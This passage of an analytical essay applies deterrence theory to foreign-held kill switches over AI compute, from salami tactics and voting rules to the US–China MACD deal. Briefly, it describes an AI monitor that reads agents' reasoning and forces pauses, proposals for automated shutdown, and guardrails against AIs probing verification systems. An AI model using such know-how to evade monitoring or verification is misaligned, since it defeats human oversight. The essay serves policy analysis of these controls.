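where u is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, A is the average gain when they do, and w is a discount for having to wait, which they set at 0.9. To find the best threshold, you try each one and see which gives the highest V.

High Persistence raises the best threshold for using the weapon, because you are less likely to lose it while you wait. High Stealth lowers the threshold, because you will probably be able to use the weapon again. Waiting is also more worthwhile when enormous stakes are possible but rare.

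A strictly single-use switch has a Stealth of zero. The table gives the lowest die roll at which such a switch is worth using, according to the same equation. In the middle column, the stakes equal the number rolled. In the last column, they double with each number, from 1 to 32, which is closer to world politics, where the worst events are far worse than ordinary ones.

| Chance the switch survives a year unused | Lowest roll worth acting on, stakes 1 to 6 | Lowest roll worth acting on, stakes 1 to 32 |
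|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 6 |
| 80% | 3 | 5 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 20% | 1 | 2 |

A holder whose switch never decays should save it for something close to the worst case, which is consistent with the single-use objection. But the lower rows are more realistic, because hosts can hedge and chips go out of date. In those rows, even a single-use switch is worth using in a moderate emergency.

In the model, using the weapon is worthwhile if today's stakes exceed w(P − S)V. This has the same form as the holder's rule, with P in place of r and wV in place of R, so R can be understood as the discounted future value of the switch. The rule can also be adjusted for cases where the switch isn't strictly single-use. If it might survive a shutdown, perhaps because a restored government wanted to keep it, the holder subtracts the chance of survival from r before multiplying by R.

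Axelrod notes in his earlier article that if a resource faces the same risk of being lost each year, its owner has more reason to use it in peacetime, when important events are far apart. A switch with an 80 per cent chance of surviving each year has only a 33 per cent chance of surviving five. If the next serious power grab is five years off, r is 0.33, and the harm needed to justify a shutdown today falls from 167 to 77.

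Axelrod and Iliev compare the model with what states did in four cases. Stuxnet, the computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, relied on four unknown software flaws, any of which somebody might have repaired. Its Persistence was therefore low, and the attackers used it quickly, as the model recommends. China did not follow the model in 2010, when it halted exports of rare earths, which are metals used in electronics, during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. China supplied 97 per cent of world exports and could probably have kept that position for years. Japan released the captain within three days, but it and other countries then invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev concluded that China had wasted its leverage on a minor quarrel.

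These cases illustrate the model but don't test it. The researchers estimated Persistence and Stealth after the event, without a fixed method, and when China's behaviour didn't fit, they concluded that China had made a mistake. They also judged the rare earths case only four years after the cut-off. For software flaws, they could cite some data: over three years, other people independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws found in two popular browsers. No such data exist for a foreign kill switch over AI compute, so any estimate of r is a guess.

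### What changes when the weapon is a deterrent

The basic trade-off and the threshold also apply to a kill switch. So does Axelrod and Iliev's warning that defenders shouldn't judge their vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low, because the attacker may be saving its best weapons. A holder that ignored three minor abuses may have been saving the switch for higher stakes. Plotters would be wrong to take this as proof that it will ignore a coup, but their mistake could hurt the holder as much as them.

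To use the switch as a deterrent, the holder has to announce it, so it can't rely on secrecy. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military threats, Schelling says that the hardest part of deterrence is communicating your own intentions. Announcing the switch also encourages the host to hedge, which lowers Persistence in the model.

The model also assigns no payoff to an unused weapon, even though a deterrent succeeds when it never has to be used. Schelling points out that a deterrent threat can be out of proportion to what it protects, because if it works, nobody has to carry it out. A switch that works only once can therefore still deter. The problem arises when someone defies the threat and the holder has to decide whether this is the crisis it was saving the switch for.

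The most important difference between Axelrod's models and a kill switch is where the stakes come from. In both models the stakes are random, like rolls of a die, and the 1979 article says explicitly that they don't depend on the choice to use the resource. Axelrod and Iliev leave deterrence, and games in which both sides make choices, to future research. Plotters can choose the stakes, so if they think the holder acts only on a five or a six, they can keep choosing fours.

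### Salami tactics

Schelling calls this salami tactics, and his example is a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. He starts to wade, going a little deeper each time. No single step seems serious enough for his parents to make a scene, but soon they are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

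Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, traces the term to Hungary in the late 1940s, where the Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his domestic rivals by getting them to abandon ever-larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami". Maass studies states that expand in small steps, and he cites a finding that since the First World War states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by taking it than by threatening someone into giving it up.

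In Maass's model of salami tactics, a state should accept a small encroachment if retaliating would harm it more than the present and future losses it could expect to reverse. A state that retaliates with a single-use switch also loses the value of keeping the switch in reserve, which makes it especially vulnerable to these tactics.

Suppose again that q = 0.3, K = 10 and R = 40, and that a grab would do the holder harm of 400. If the plotters attempt it all at once, a shutdown avoids an expected harm of 120, far more than K + R = 50, so the holder acts. If they divide it into ten steps of 40 each, such as a friendly judge or a new surveillance power, a shutdown over any one step avoids an expected harm of only 12. A holder with a reusable switch would still act, since 12 is more than 10, but a holder with a single-use switch would not act at any of the ten steps, since 12 is less than 50.

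If the holder thinks the first step will lead to the other nine, it should count their harm too. With these numbers, it should act at the first step if it puts the chance of the rest following at more than about 35 per cent. But it has little evidence of a plan that early, and the harm it can still prevent shrinks with each step it waits. By the seventh step, only 160 of the harm is still to come, which is below the bar of 167. Using the switch would then no longer be worthwhile, even if the holder were certain of the whole plan, unless a shutdown could also undo the earlier steps.

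The exception for grabs that would end the switch also applies here. If the holder knows that the tenth step is to disable the switch, saving the switch is worth nothing and the bar drops to 33. Each step, at 40, is then enough to justify a shutdown. But plotters have more reason to hide that last step than any other.

The switch may weaken while the holder waits, even though each further delay seems to do little harm and brings more evidence. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical study of agreements to restrain AI, finds that growth in compute shortens the time a state has to respond to a violation. If the host's growing reserve of chips cut q from 0.3 to 0.1 while the holder waited, the harm needed to justify a shutdown would rise from 167 to 500.

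Salami tactics can work even when both sides see where they lead. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states dividing territory, where the state with more land is more likely to win a war. Both sides know everything about the game, including that each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. The weaker state concedes anyway, because the stronger state keeps each demand small enough that fighting isn't worth it. In some versions of the model, this continues until the weaker state is eliminated.

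In Fearon's model, war becomes possible when power shifts in a jump, for example when taking the far bank of a river gives an army a sudden advantage. A power grab may contain such jumps too. Plotters can replace judges one at a time, but expelling inspectors or arresting the opposition is harder to do gradually. An agreement about a kill switch could try to put its red lines at steps like these. Axelrod noticed that the writers of arms treaties avoid jumps by dividing a withdrawal into even stages, so that neither side gains enough at any stage to make cheating worthwhile, and a clever plotter would divide a coup in the same way.

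Gurantz and Hirsch (2017), in *Fear, Appeasement, and the Effectiveness of Deterrence*, show that under some conditions a defender can credibly threaten war over a very minor transgression, because committing it would reveal that the challenger is likely to be aggressive later. The threat can work even if the defender initially thought the challenger was probably harmless. For a kill switch, the best trigger for such a threat is tampering with the chips, even a few dozen of them. Appointing a friendly judge would be a poor trigger, because honest governments do it all the time.

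Letting a small step pass does not always look weak. *When to Appease and When to Punish* models a small attack that a larger one can follow, and in one outcome, contrary to the usual view, appeasement does not invite further attacks. This gives some support for saving the switch, as long as the plotters don't see the holder's restraint as weakness.

Schelling suggests that a country that can't mark every line clearly may gain from a reputation for sometimes reacting when it didn't need to, which he compares to placing an occasional booby trap at random. A holder that can use its switch only once can't build that reputation by practice. It could still leave the plotters unsure which step will trigger a shutdown. If each of the ten steps carries a 13 per cent chance of a shutdown, the chance that at least one of them triggers it is about 75 per cent. But the plotters would have to believe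 in that 13 per cent chance, and they can work out that the holder would be better off waiting at each step.

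## How could the holder make the threat believable?

If waiting is the holder's best choice at every step of a power grab, the plotters won't believe a promise to act, because they can also work out that waiting is best. The holder has to change its situation in advance so that waiting is either impossible or worse than acting.

Schelling argues that a threat can work no matter how much carrying it out would hurt the person making it, as long as the other side believes it. For example, pedestrians stop trucks by stepping out in front of them. An army that wants its enemy to believe it won't retreat burns the bridge behind it. In his view, deterrence usually fails because the other side thinks the threatener forgot to get rid of an option. The holder of a single-use switch has an obvious way out, since it can always save the switch for something worse.

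### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to show that they mean a threat. They can tie their hands by arranging to be punished later, usually by their own voters, if they don't follow through. Or they can sink costs by spending money beforehand that they won't get back whatever happens.

A holder could tie its hands by passing a law that orders its officials to withhold continue messages if the host expels the inspectors. A president who ignored the law would have to answer to the courts and voters. The holder could also sink costs by spending billions on a control centre staffed day and night.

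The rule for when the holder should act shows why these work differently. Let B be the penalty the holder suffers for failing to act. It now acts if

qH + B > K + rR

In the earlier example of a government that uses AI to spy on opposition politicians, the holder saved its switch because a shutdown would avoid an expected harm of 24 but lose the holder 50. A penalty above 26 for not acting would reverse that decision. A penalty can also deter plotters who know about it. The plotters who didn't know how much the holder valued its switch put the chance of a shutdown at 44 per cent. If they knew the holder faced a penalty of 25, they would put it at 75 per cent, which is just enough to deter them.

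The formula excludes the cost of the control centre because that money is spent whatever the holder decides. The spending can only serve as evidence that the holder would use the switch, and for a single-use switch that evidence is ambiguous. A state that pays billions for a switch clearly values having one, which may make it more reluctant to lose it by using it. Spending on something useful only in a shutdown, such as a two-year stock of the goods the holder buys from the host, would be more convincing.

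A stockpile also makes the shutdown cheaper to carry out, so it ties the holder's hands a little. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) makes a similar point about mobilising troops, which costs money now and improves the chance of winning later. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, but in Slantchev's, where one act both sinks costs and ties hands, they sometimes do. A large stockpile therefore doesn't prove to plotters that the holder would go through with the shutdown.

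*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) describes two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs are fixed payments that fall due later, such as wages for the control centre's staff. Reducible costs are payments made now that the holder can recover by carrying out the threat. For example, it could deposit money with a neutral bank and get it back only if it responded to a power grab. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds made a threat more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs helped when they were low. Even a small deposit might therefore make the threat more credible, though it would also give the holder a financial reason to see a power grab where there wasn't one.

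Fearon finds that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands makes war more likely. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that governments mostly refuse to tie their hands because they want to be able to stay out of the wrong war. He reports that every alliance since 1945 has wording flexible enough to give its members some room to stay out. A kill-switch treaty would probably have similar wording, which plotters would read closely.

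Schelling's example of such a loophole is Berlin. The Western powers had troops in the western part of the city, and the Soviets never dared to take it. The Western powers' obligation to the city as a whole was vaguer, so when the Wall went up, they could decide they had no duty to knock it down. But Reiter's argument is about commitments to go to war, where a mistake can be catastrophic. A mistaken shutdown would be bad but survivable, so a holder might accept a more binding commitment than an ally does.

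Standing orders are an easier way to make a commitment binding. Schelling mentions a 1949 Norwegian directive that required officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order, and to assume that any order to stop was false. A holder could order its control-centre staff to let the permissions lapse after a named event and to ignore last-minute instructions to the contrary. The host could pass a matching law, while its government was still honest, that makes it illegal to order its engineers to bypass the switch. The plotters would then have to win over the engineers too.

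### Automatic shutdown

Continue messages make the threat more believable because the chips stop unless the holder keeps sending them. An ordinary off-switch leaves the chips running while the holder's government debates whether to use it. Under continue messages, plotters can no longer benefit from a long debate, because they need a decision in their favour before the current permission expires.

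However, nobody wants to make the same decision every day. The holder will soon have a computer send the messages, which restores the original default because they will continue unless somebody decides to stop them. To keep the default reversed, the holder would have to require human approval from time to time, or program the computer to stop sending when it receives certain evidence.

OpenAI uses a reversed default to control its own AI agents. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI can accept unnecessary pauses because it controls the agents and can restart them. A foreign holder that stopped a country's compute because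 it was still unsure after 30 minutes might never be able to stop it again.

The Soviet Union built a nuclear system, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter, that reacted to losing contact with the country's leadership. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) explains that, once switched on, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one, it checked whether it could still reach the leadership. Engadget's *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction* reports that the system stayed dormant if the link still worked and otherwise passed the decision to launch to a junior officer in a bunker.

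So silence alone would not make Dead Hand launch. The system also needed evidence of an explosion, and then a human decision. In *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls*, a chapter of the same book, Reiter (2025) concludes that no state, including the Soviet Union, has ever given a computer the power to start a war. A basic continue-message switch has fewer safeguards than Dead Hand, because silence alone stops the chips.

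Nuclear planners distinguish between positive control, which ensures that weapons work when the proper authority orders their use, and negative control, which stops them from working otherwise. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, uses this distinction to discuss automated launch systems. Requiring continue messages strengthens the holder's positive control but weakens its negative control, because a cut cable or a fire in the control centre would stop the host's AI just as a deliberate shutdown would. A third country could also jam the messages to stop the host's AI and leave the holder to take the blame.

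Plotters could exploit the fear of such accidents. They might stage a few broken links in quiet years, complain about the cost, and persuade the holder to replace daily permissions with monthly ones.

False alarms are a bigger problem if the computer also decides when to stop. Suppose 20 hosts use such a system for 50 years, a total of 1,000 country-years. A power grab occurs in 1 per cent of those years, and the system detects nine out of ten. In 2 per cent of the other years it raises a false alarm. It would stop the compute of a plotting government 9 times and of an innocent one about 20 times. After 20 years, roughly a third of the hosts would have had a false alarm, and many might have removed the switch before it was needed.

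It isn't certain that automation makes a threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO not to help. Some read a vague threat, others an explicit nuclear threat, and others an explicit nuclear threat that an automated system would carry out. The explicit threats were clearly more credible than the vague one. Automation added to this effect in some form in all three studies, but inconsistently. Among the public, automated threats also increased support for military spending compared with the vague threat.

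These answers come from a questionnaire about nuclear war, so they are only a rough guide to how a cabinet would react to a kill switch. But they suggest that a holder would gain more from stating exactly what will trigger a shutdown than from handing the decision to a machine. Respondents also wanted to spend more on defence, and a host might similarly start building up its own reserve of chips.

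### Leaving out the human sign-off

Under the US–China deal, a country that secretly broke the rules might build a decisive lead within days. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's critique of the deal, fears that its rival would still be deliberating, or would hold back because of the economic damage. As a possible fix, he proposes programming "highly reliable AI systems" to bomb the data centres if they detect a violation, without human approval. With a kill switch, the AI could stop sending continue messages instead.

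This would deal with the single-use objection directly. A computer would not save the switch for later unless somebody programmed it to, so rR drops out of the rule. In the spying example, the AI would use the switch because the avoided harm of 24 exceeds the immediate cost of 10.

But the AI would need to recognize a power grab. The LessWrong critique *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* contrasts the US–China deal with nuclear deterrence, where radar stations can detect a missile launch and both sides know it. The sign of dangerous AI development would be more like a panel of quarrelsome experts agreeing that missiles might be in the air. A power grab is at least as hard to identify as dangerous AI development. If a president postpones an election because of a flood, lawyers may argue for months about whether that was legal. An AI could more easily watch for physical signs, such as tampering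 with chips, but plotters could then leave those steps until last.

Hackers are another danger. War on the Rocks has published a warning that attackers could exploit an automated nuclear system to start a war between their enemies, and that people may not understand how a machine-learning system reaches its decisions. People also tend to trust computers too much, so the staff assigned to catch the AI's mistakes might miss them. A faction in the holder's own government might try to take over the AI, since whoever controlled it could stop another country's compute.

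Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that either side may seize or sabotage vulnerable data centres during a false alarm because it fears losing them if it waits. If no human can call off the shutdown, an innocent host has even more reason to seize the hardware at the first sign of trouble.

A holder would want an override, but the threat is only fully believable without one. Publishing the AI's code wouldn't prove that the holder had no second way to send messages. Schelling thought it would be hard to stop the Soviets from expecting America to find a way to give them what his children called "one more chance", and plotters would probably expect the same of the holder.

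A countdown might be a reasonable compromise. If inspectors lose access, for example, the permissions could be set to expire in 72 hours unless the host lets them back in. This would give the host what Schelling, borrowing from law, calls the "last clear chance", under which the blame for an accident falls on the party who could still have avoided it when the other no longer could. An innocent host could stop the shutdown by readmitting the inspectors. Plotters would get three days' warning, which matters if they expect to finish within two days, but not much if they need AI for months.

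### How many holders must agree?

If several states jointly hold the switch, their voting rule also affects whether anyone believes the threat. MacAskill's plan for Forethought does not specify that rule.

Suppose five holders each have an independent 0.7 chance of acting against a real power grab. If any one of them can trigger a shutdown, the chance of a shutdown is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 0.998. If four must agree, it is 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵, or 0.53. Now suppose each holder also has a 5 per cent chance each year of wanting a shutdown for a bad reason, such as a trade dispute.

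| Holders needed for a shutdown | Chance of acting against a real power grab | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.8% | 23% |
| Two | 97% | 2.3% |
| Three | 84% | 0.1% |
| Four | 53% | 0.003% |
| All five | 17% | Almost zero |

The plotters in the earlier example would give up only if they expected at least a 75 per cent chance of a shutdown. A rule of three meets that threshold with little risk of misuse, but a rule of four does not meet it. If a shutdown needed two-thirds of the founders, the share MacAskill requires for decrypting the model weights, six of the eight founders other than the United States would have to act. If each had the same 0.7 chance of acting, at least six would act only 55 per cent of the time.

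These figures depend on the holders deciding independently, which is doubtful. Allies share intelligence, so one misleading report could convince all of them that nothing is wrong. They may also sell to the same host and fear the same retaliation. In the extreme case they all act or none does, so every rule gives 70 per cent and five holders are no more credible than one.

A rule that lets any one holder act can also make each less likely to do so, because each would prefer another to act and take the blame. Suppose a shutdown spares every holder a loss of 100, but the one that orders it loses 40. A single holder would certainly act. With five, each has about a 20 per cent chance of acting, the level at which acting and waiting are equally good for each holder. The chance that anyone acts is then only 68 per cent.

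Letting any one holder trigger the switch also makes misuse more likely, as the table shows. The LessWrong critic of the US–China deal imagines Chinese leaders worrying that an unstable American president might trigger the destruction of both countries' compute. With five holders, that worry would apply to five leaders. If one of them used the switch recklessly, the other four could no longer use it, even if they had been saving it.

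If the system relies on continue messages, plotters can prevent a shutdown by getting enough holders to keep signing. If a shutdown requires four of the five holders to stop signing, two signatures are enough to prevent it, so the plotters could offer one government a trade deal and threaten a second.

Dividing the host's compute among several holders has a similar weakness. Davidson considers how the US–China deal would change if Europe caught up in AI and placed some of its data centres within America's reach and others within China's. America could no longer stop Europe alone and would have to trust China to do its part. If both had to act and each had an independent 70 per cent chance of doing its part, they would succeed 49 per cent of the time.

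### What one host learns from another

When the holder fails to act, plotters learn something about how willing it is to act. Suppose they think the holder is equally likely to be firm, meaning it acts in 80 per cent of serious cases, or reluctant, meaning it acts in 20 per cent, so they expect a shutdown half the time. If a serious case passes without one, they should think the holder is four times as likely to be reluctant as firm, and the chance of a shutdown next time falls to 32 per cent. After a second such case it falls to about 24 per cent. They learn much less from a minor case, because even a firm holder would let it pass.

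The holder's response to one host also affects whether plotters in other countries believe its threat. If it does nothing when one host expels its inspectors, it tells every other host that expelling inspectors is safe. Schelling describes America's Cold War threats as interdependent in this way. America had to react in one place so that the Soviets would believe it would react in another. If the Soviets were allowed to take California, he writes, nobody could persuade them that America would defend Texas.

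This suggests that a holder with switches in ten countries should act early to deter the other nine, but the economist Reinhard Selten showed in 1978 that this argument is weaker than it looks. In his chain-store paradox, a company has shops in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a shop, and if it does, the company decides whether to start a price war that would hurt them both. In the last town, the company has no later rivals to deter, so it won't fight. The rivals know this, so a fight in the 19th town wouldn't deter the last rival, and the same reasoning runs back to the first town. Selten accepted the logic but still expected a company in that position to fight.

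David Kreps and Robert Wilson replied in 1982 that the paradox depends on the rivals being sure of the company's motives. If the rivals think there is a small chance that the company likes fighting, even a company that doesn't should fight in the early towns so that later rivals stay unsure. This holds as long as being left alone in the next town is worth more than a fight costs.

In their model, a rival stays out of a town if it thinks the chance of a fight is at least b. With n towns left, it stays out if it thinks there is at least a bⁿ chance that the company likes fighting. At the earlier threshold of 75 per cent, a kill-switch holder with one host needs plotters to think there is at least a 75 per cent chance that it is firm. With ten hosts, a chance of 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 per cent, is enough to deter plotters in the first.

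Using a single-use switch can make the holder's later threats more believable only if the holder also has switches in other countries. Ten possible crises with the same host don't help, because the holder may have no switch left there after the first shutdown. In MacAskill's plan, half the data centres are in the United States, and the allies would have no second host of that importance where a reputation for firmness could help them.

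A holder with many switches would lose the least if it built its reputation by using one against a small country. This would be hard on the small country, and it might not convince the large ones, which could reasonably conclude that the holder acts only when it has little to lose.

### What to reveal and what to hide

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling writes that the power to hurt works best when held in reserve, but that people often communicate it by using it. Using a kill switch may also teach the host how to defeat it. Brendan Green and Austin Long discuss a similar dilemma about military capabilities that depend on secrecy in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020). A state that reveals such a capability may gain influence over its rival in peacetime, but the rival can then prepare a defence.

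In the earlier example, plotters would be deterred only if they believed there was at least a 75 per cent chance of a successful shutdown. If they think the switch has only a 70 per cent chance of working, they won't be deterred even if they are certain that the holder will try it. A demonstration could remove that doubt, but it might also show the host's engineers how to protect some of their machines. Suppose this lowered q from 0.3 to 0.2 and the damage to the plotters from 50 to 35. By the same formula, the required probability would rise to 60 ÷ 55, which is more than 1, so even the certainty of a successful shutdown wouldn't deter them.

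The holder could avoid most of this problem by demonstrating the switch in a neutral laboratory. Engineers from the host could choose a few hundred chips at random from a shipment and watch them stop. The engineers would learn that the switch works without learning which of their own data centres would fail first or which emergency systems would keep running.

The holder can also publish the law, the trigger and the voting rule without weakening the switch. The holder does have to hide the secret keys and any tamper-detection method that an engineer could evade if he knew about it.

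A second, undeclared switch is more tempting and more dangerous. It wouldn't deter anyone, but it might stop the chips after plotters had disabled the declared one. If the host's engineers found it in peacetime, however, their government would learn that the holder had lied about the agreement and would have good reason to remove both switches.

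## Would the holder accept the damage to its own economy?

In the examples so far, the holder immediately lost 10 from a shutdown, much less than the 40 it lost by giving up the switch. That is plausible if the host is a small country that can't do much in return. It is less plausible if the host can switch off the holder's compute too, because then the holder has to sacrifice its own AI economy to enforce the agreement.

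The fullest proposal for such an arrangement is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The US–China deal and mutually assured compute destruction (MACD) both come from this scenario, which Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in July 2026. It describes what they think governments should do, and they put the chance that something like it will happen at 5 to 20 per cent.

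### The deal in *AI 2040*

In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to prevent an intelligence explosion, a burst of very fast progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. They delay superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) until 2040.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the deal has to work even if each side tries as hard as it can to cheat. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and use sales records to trace the old ones. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that this would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, which would all go to data centres that the other side can audit. It calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The greater danger is that a government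 misuses the known chips.

Under the deal, AI companies publish their research and the two governments hold back improvements in software, but compute keeps growing. Kokotajlo says in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a country one year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033, because it would have more chips and several more years of research. If the deal collapsed then, the race would be faster than if nobody had signed it. The proposal would therefore let each country destroy whatever the other has built since the deal began.

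New American chips would need "continue" messages from China to keep running, and new Chinese chips would need them from the United States. In case someone finds a way to bypass the messages, the new American data centres would also be in Mongolia, where China could seize them, and the new Chinese ones in Canada, where the United States could. Kokotajlo recommends using both methods, though he thinks either might be enough. He isn't committed to those two countries and expects others to volunteer in return for money and influence.

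Canada and Mongolia would also become holders, since they could destroy the data centres on their own soil. Kokotajlo expects complicated bargaining over who gets that power and thinks it could plausibly make the deal fail. Friedman complains that the plan treats the two countries as convenient pieces of land when they have governments with interests of their own.

Because each country keeps its old compute in cold storage, a shutdown is supposed to return both to where they started, but neither could easily live with that by the time it happened. In the scenario, economic output roughly doubles every year and only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. People live on a citizens' dividend that the government pegs to compute. In *Introducing Plan A*, it rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. A president who provoked a shutdown would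 cut off most voters' main income, and they would have no jobs to return to.

The figures are guesses, because nobody has seen an economy like this. But the more useful AI becomes, the more both sides lose by enforcing the deal, and that would be true even in a much less extraordinary economy.

### Catching a breach in time

Tom Davidson is sympathetic to the plan, but his critique for Forethought gives three ways MACD could fail. The other side might not detect a breach, might not be able to destroy the compute fast enough, or might choose not to.

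Detection and destruction both depend on how fast an intelligence explosion would be. The authors expect compute to grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and more slowly after that. Davidson works out that the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033, and about 100 times as much again by 2040. The authors also estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so:

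- by 2033, the explosion is 5 × 5 = 25 times faster
- by 2040, it is 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times faster, which Davidson rounds to 600.

An explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. If inspectors needed two days to confirm a breach, they would use up a seventh of the available time in 2033 and would be too late in 2040.

A lot depends on that factor of five, which is an estimate for AI systems that don't exist yet. If ten times as much compute only doubled the speed, the explosion would still take three months in 2033 and about three weeks in 2040, so governments would have some time to argue. Davidson also considers the possibility that a shortage of compute would prevent an intelligence explosion if there were no deal, in which case the deal would create the danger it was meant to contain.

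Software could make a breach faster still. Under the deal, companies can research new algorithms but must publish them, and the governments then ban any they consider too dangerous. A country that broke the deal could start using all the banned algorithms at once.

Kokotajlo proposes detecting misbehaviour by having research data centres post their logs online as the work happens, where rival companies and foreign governments can read them. Monthly inspections would give a company a month to misbehave between visits, and a few officials might not understand what they were looking at. Public logs should work well against a careless or overconfident company, but a government planning to cheat would presumably start by falsifying them.

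Davidson worries about cheats who attack the verification system, and suggests that AIs worldwide should have guardrails against looking for flaws in it. He admits this is tricky, because the engineers who maintain the system have to look for the same flaws to fix them.

According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, monitoring must be strict enough to deter cheating while still leaving both countries better off inside the agreement than outside it. More monitoring is needed as compute grows, even if neither country gains on the other. The two countries could plan for this by agreeing on detection standards that tighten over time, or on an earlier date for resuming AI development.

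Even destroying the machines promptly might be too late, because a country that cheated would keep its lead if it had already copied its models and research elsewhere. Davidson suggests banning a country's armed forces from the whole area around its overseas data centres, which would at least make it harder to fly in troops to defend them.

### Why retaliation protects the cheat

Davidson is most concerned that a country able to punish a breach would decide not to. The name MACD is borrowed from mutually assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can still destroy the other after being attacked. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, sets out the attacker's calculation. A first strike that succeeds wins some prize, while one that fails brings retaliation. Attacking makes sense only if the prize is worth more than

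(cost of attacking + chance of failure × damage from retaliation) ÷ chance of success

Suppose an attack costs 10 and has a 10 per cent chance of success, and that retaliation would do damage of 1,000 if it failed. To justify the attack, the prize would have to be worth more than (10 + 900) ÷ 0.1, or 9,100. If retaliation would do damage of 2,000, that threshold would rise to 18,100. The threat of worse retaliation therefore makes both countries safer from a first strike.

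Under MACD, the country enforcing the deal has to fear retaliation, so the same fear that prevents a nuclear attack prevents the punishment of a breach. Suppose the United States starts an intelligence explosion and China finds out. If China withholds its continue messages, the United States will withhold its own, and both countries will lose everything they have built since the deal. If China does nothing or joins the race, both keep their data centres. The worse the retaliation, the more reason China has to let the breach pass.

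China would also be very likely to face retaliation. Once America had lost its new data centres, China would have almost nothing left to switch off, and America would fall behind if it let China's data centres keep running.

The losses would not be equal either. Davidson notes that in the scenario's 2040, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute, China 20 per cent and everyone else 45 per cent. The compute in cold storage is still divided as it was before the deal, with 80 per cent for the United States, 8 per cent for China and 12 per cent for everyone else. The table combines these shares with 10,000-fold growth in compute, on the assumption that every country loses everything outside cold storage. Its unit is the world's total compute before the deal.

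| | Compute in 2040 | Compute left after MACD |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,500 | 0.8 |
| China | 2,000 | 0.08 |
| Everyone else | 4,500 | 0.12 |

China would keep what it had learned about algorithms and chipmaking, so it would still be better placed than it is today. But punishing an American breach would weaken it relative to the United States. The United States would probably also have saved its new models. If China cheated, the United States would increase its lead by punishing it. America's threat is therefore more believable than China's, at least if the leaders care mainly about who is ahead.

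The plan would let the rival destroy chip factories and robots as well as data centres, to stop a cheat from rebuilding. Davidson concludes that carrying out MACD would destroy most of the physical economy. He expects companies to resist, and points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips. Lobbyists would have little time to act in a crisis that lasts hours. They would probably do more to weaken the plan years earlier, by persuading the negotiators to exempt the most valuable factories.

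The rule from the earlier examples, that the holder should act if qH > K + rR, shows how this problem differs from the single-use problem. If China did nothing, an American superintelligence could probably defeat its switch, so r is close to zero and China has almost no reason to save the switch for later. Its reason to hesitate is K, the immediate damage to its own economy. Suppose a disaster caused by American superintelligence would do China harm of 1,000, and losing its own new compute would do it harm of 200. China should act only if a shutdown would lower the chance of disaster by more than 20 percentage points. If China's economy came to depend twice as much on AI, that threshold would rise to 40 points. Growing dependence could therefore make a threat that was believable in 2031 no longer believable by 2038, even if nobody changed the deal or tampered with a chip.

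Davidson thinks MACD would therefore be stable only if both governments stayed strongly convinced that a fast intelligence explosion was too dangerous to risk. They would have to stay convinced from 2029 to 2040, through at least two American presidential elections.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo agrees that the costs would be huge and says they are supposed to be. If destroying compute cost little, governments might do it over a tariff they didn't like. He wants a kill switch that a government would use only to prevent something even worse, and he would leave other disputes to ordinary diplomacy.

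Kokotajlo's example is a Chinese company that makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let AI systems keep learning while they work. This could be very profitable, but it would also undermine safety testing, because testers examine a model before its release and it might pick up dangerous abilities afterwards. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators don't. He accepts that an American threat to destroy all the compute over this might not be credible, but Washington could still threaten tariffs, or not invite China to the next Olympics. In the scenario, the two countries' leaders yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban on condition that the United States adopts one too.

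This explains why nobody would press the button in a minor dispute. In a major one, the holder would press it only if the danger looked worse than the economic damage at the time, and Kokotajlo concedes that it might not. He imagines a new president who is enthusiastic about AI, and American companies that have made real progress on safety and think they can now build superintelligence without much risk. Europe, China and Russia have doubts but think it will probably be fine. They might be "too chicken to blow up the data centres", and the United States would go ahead.

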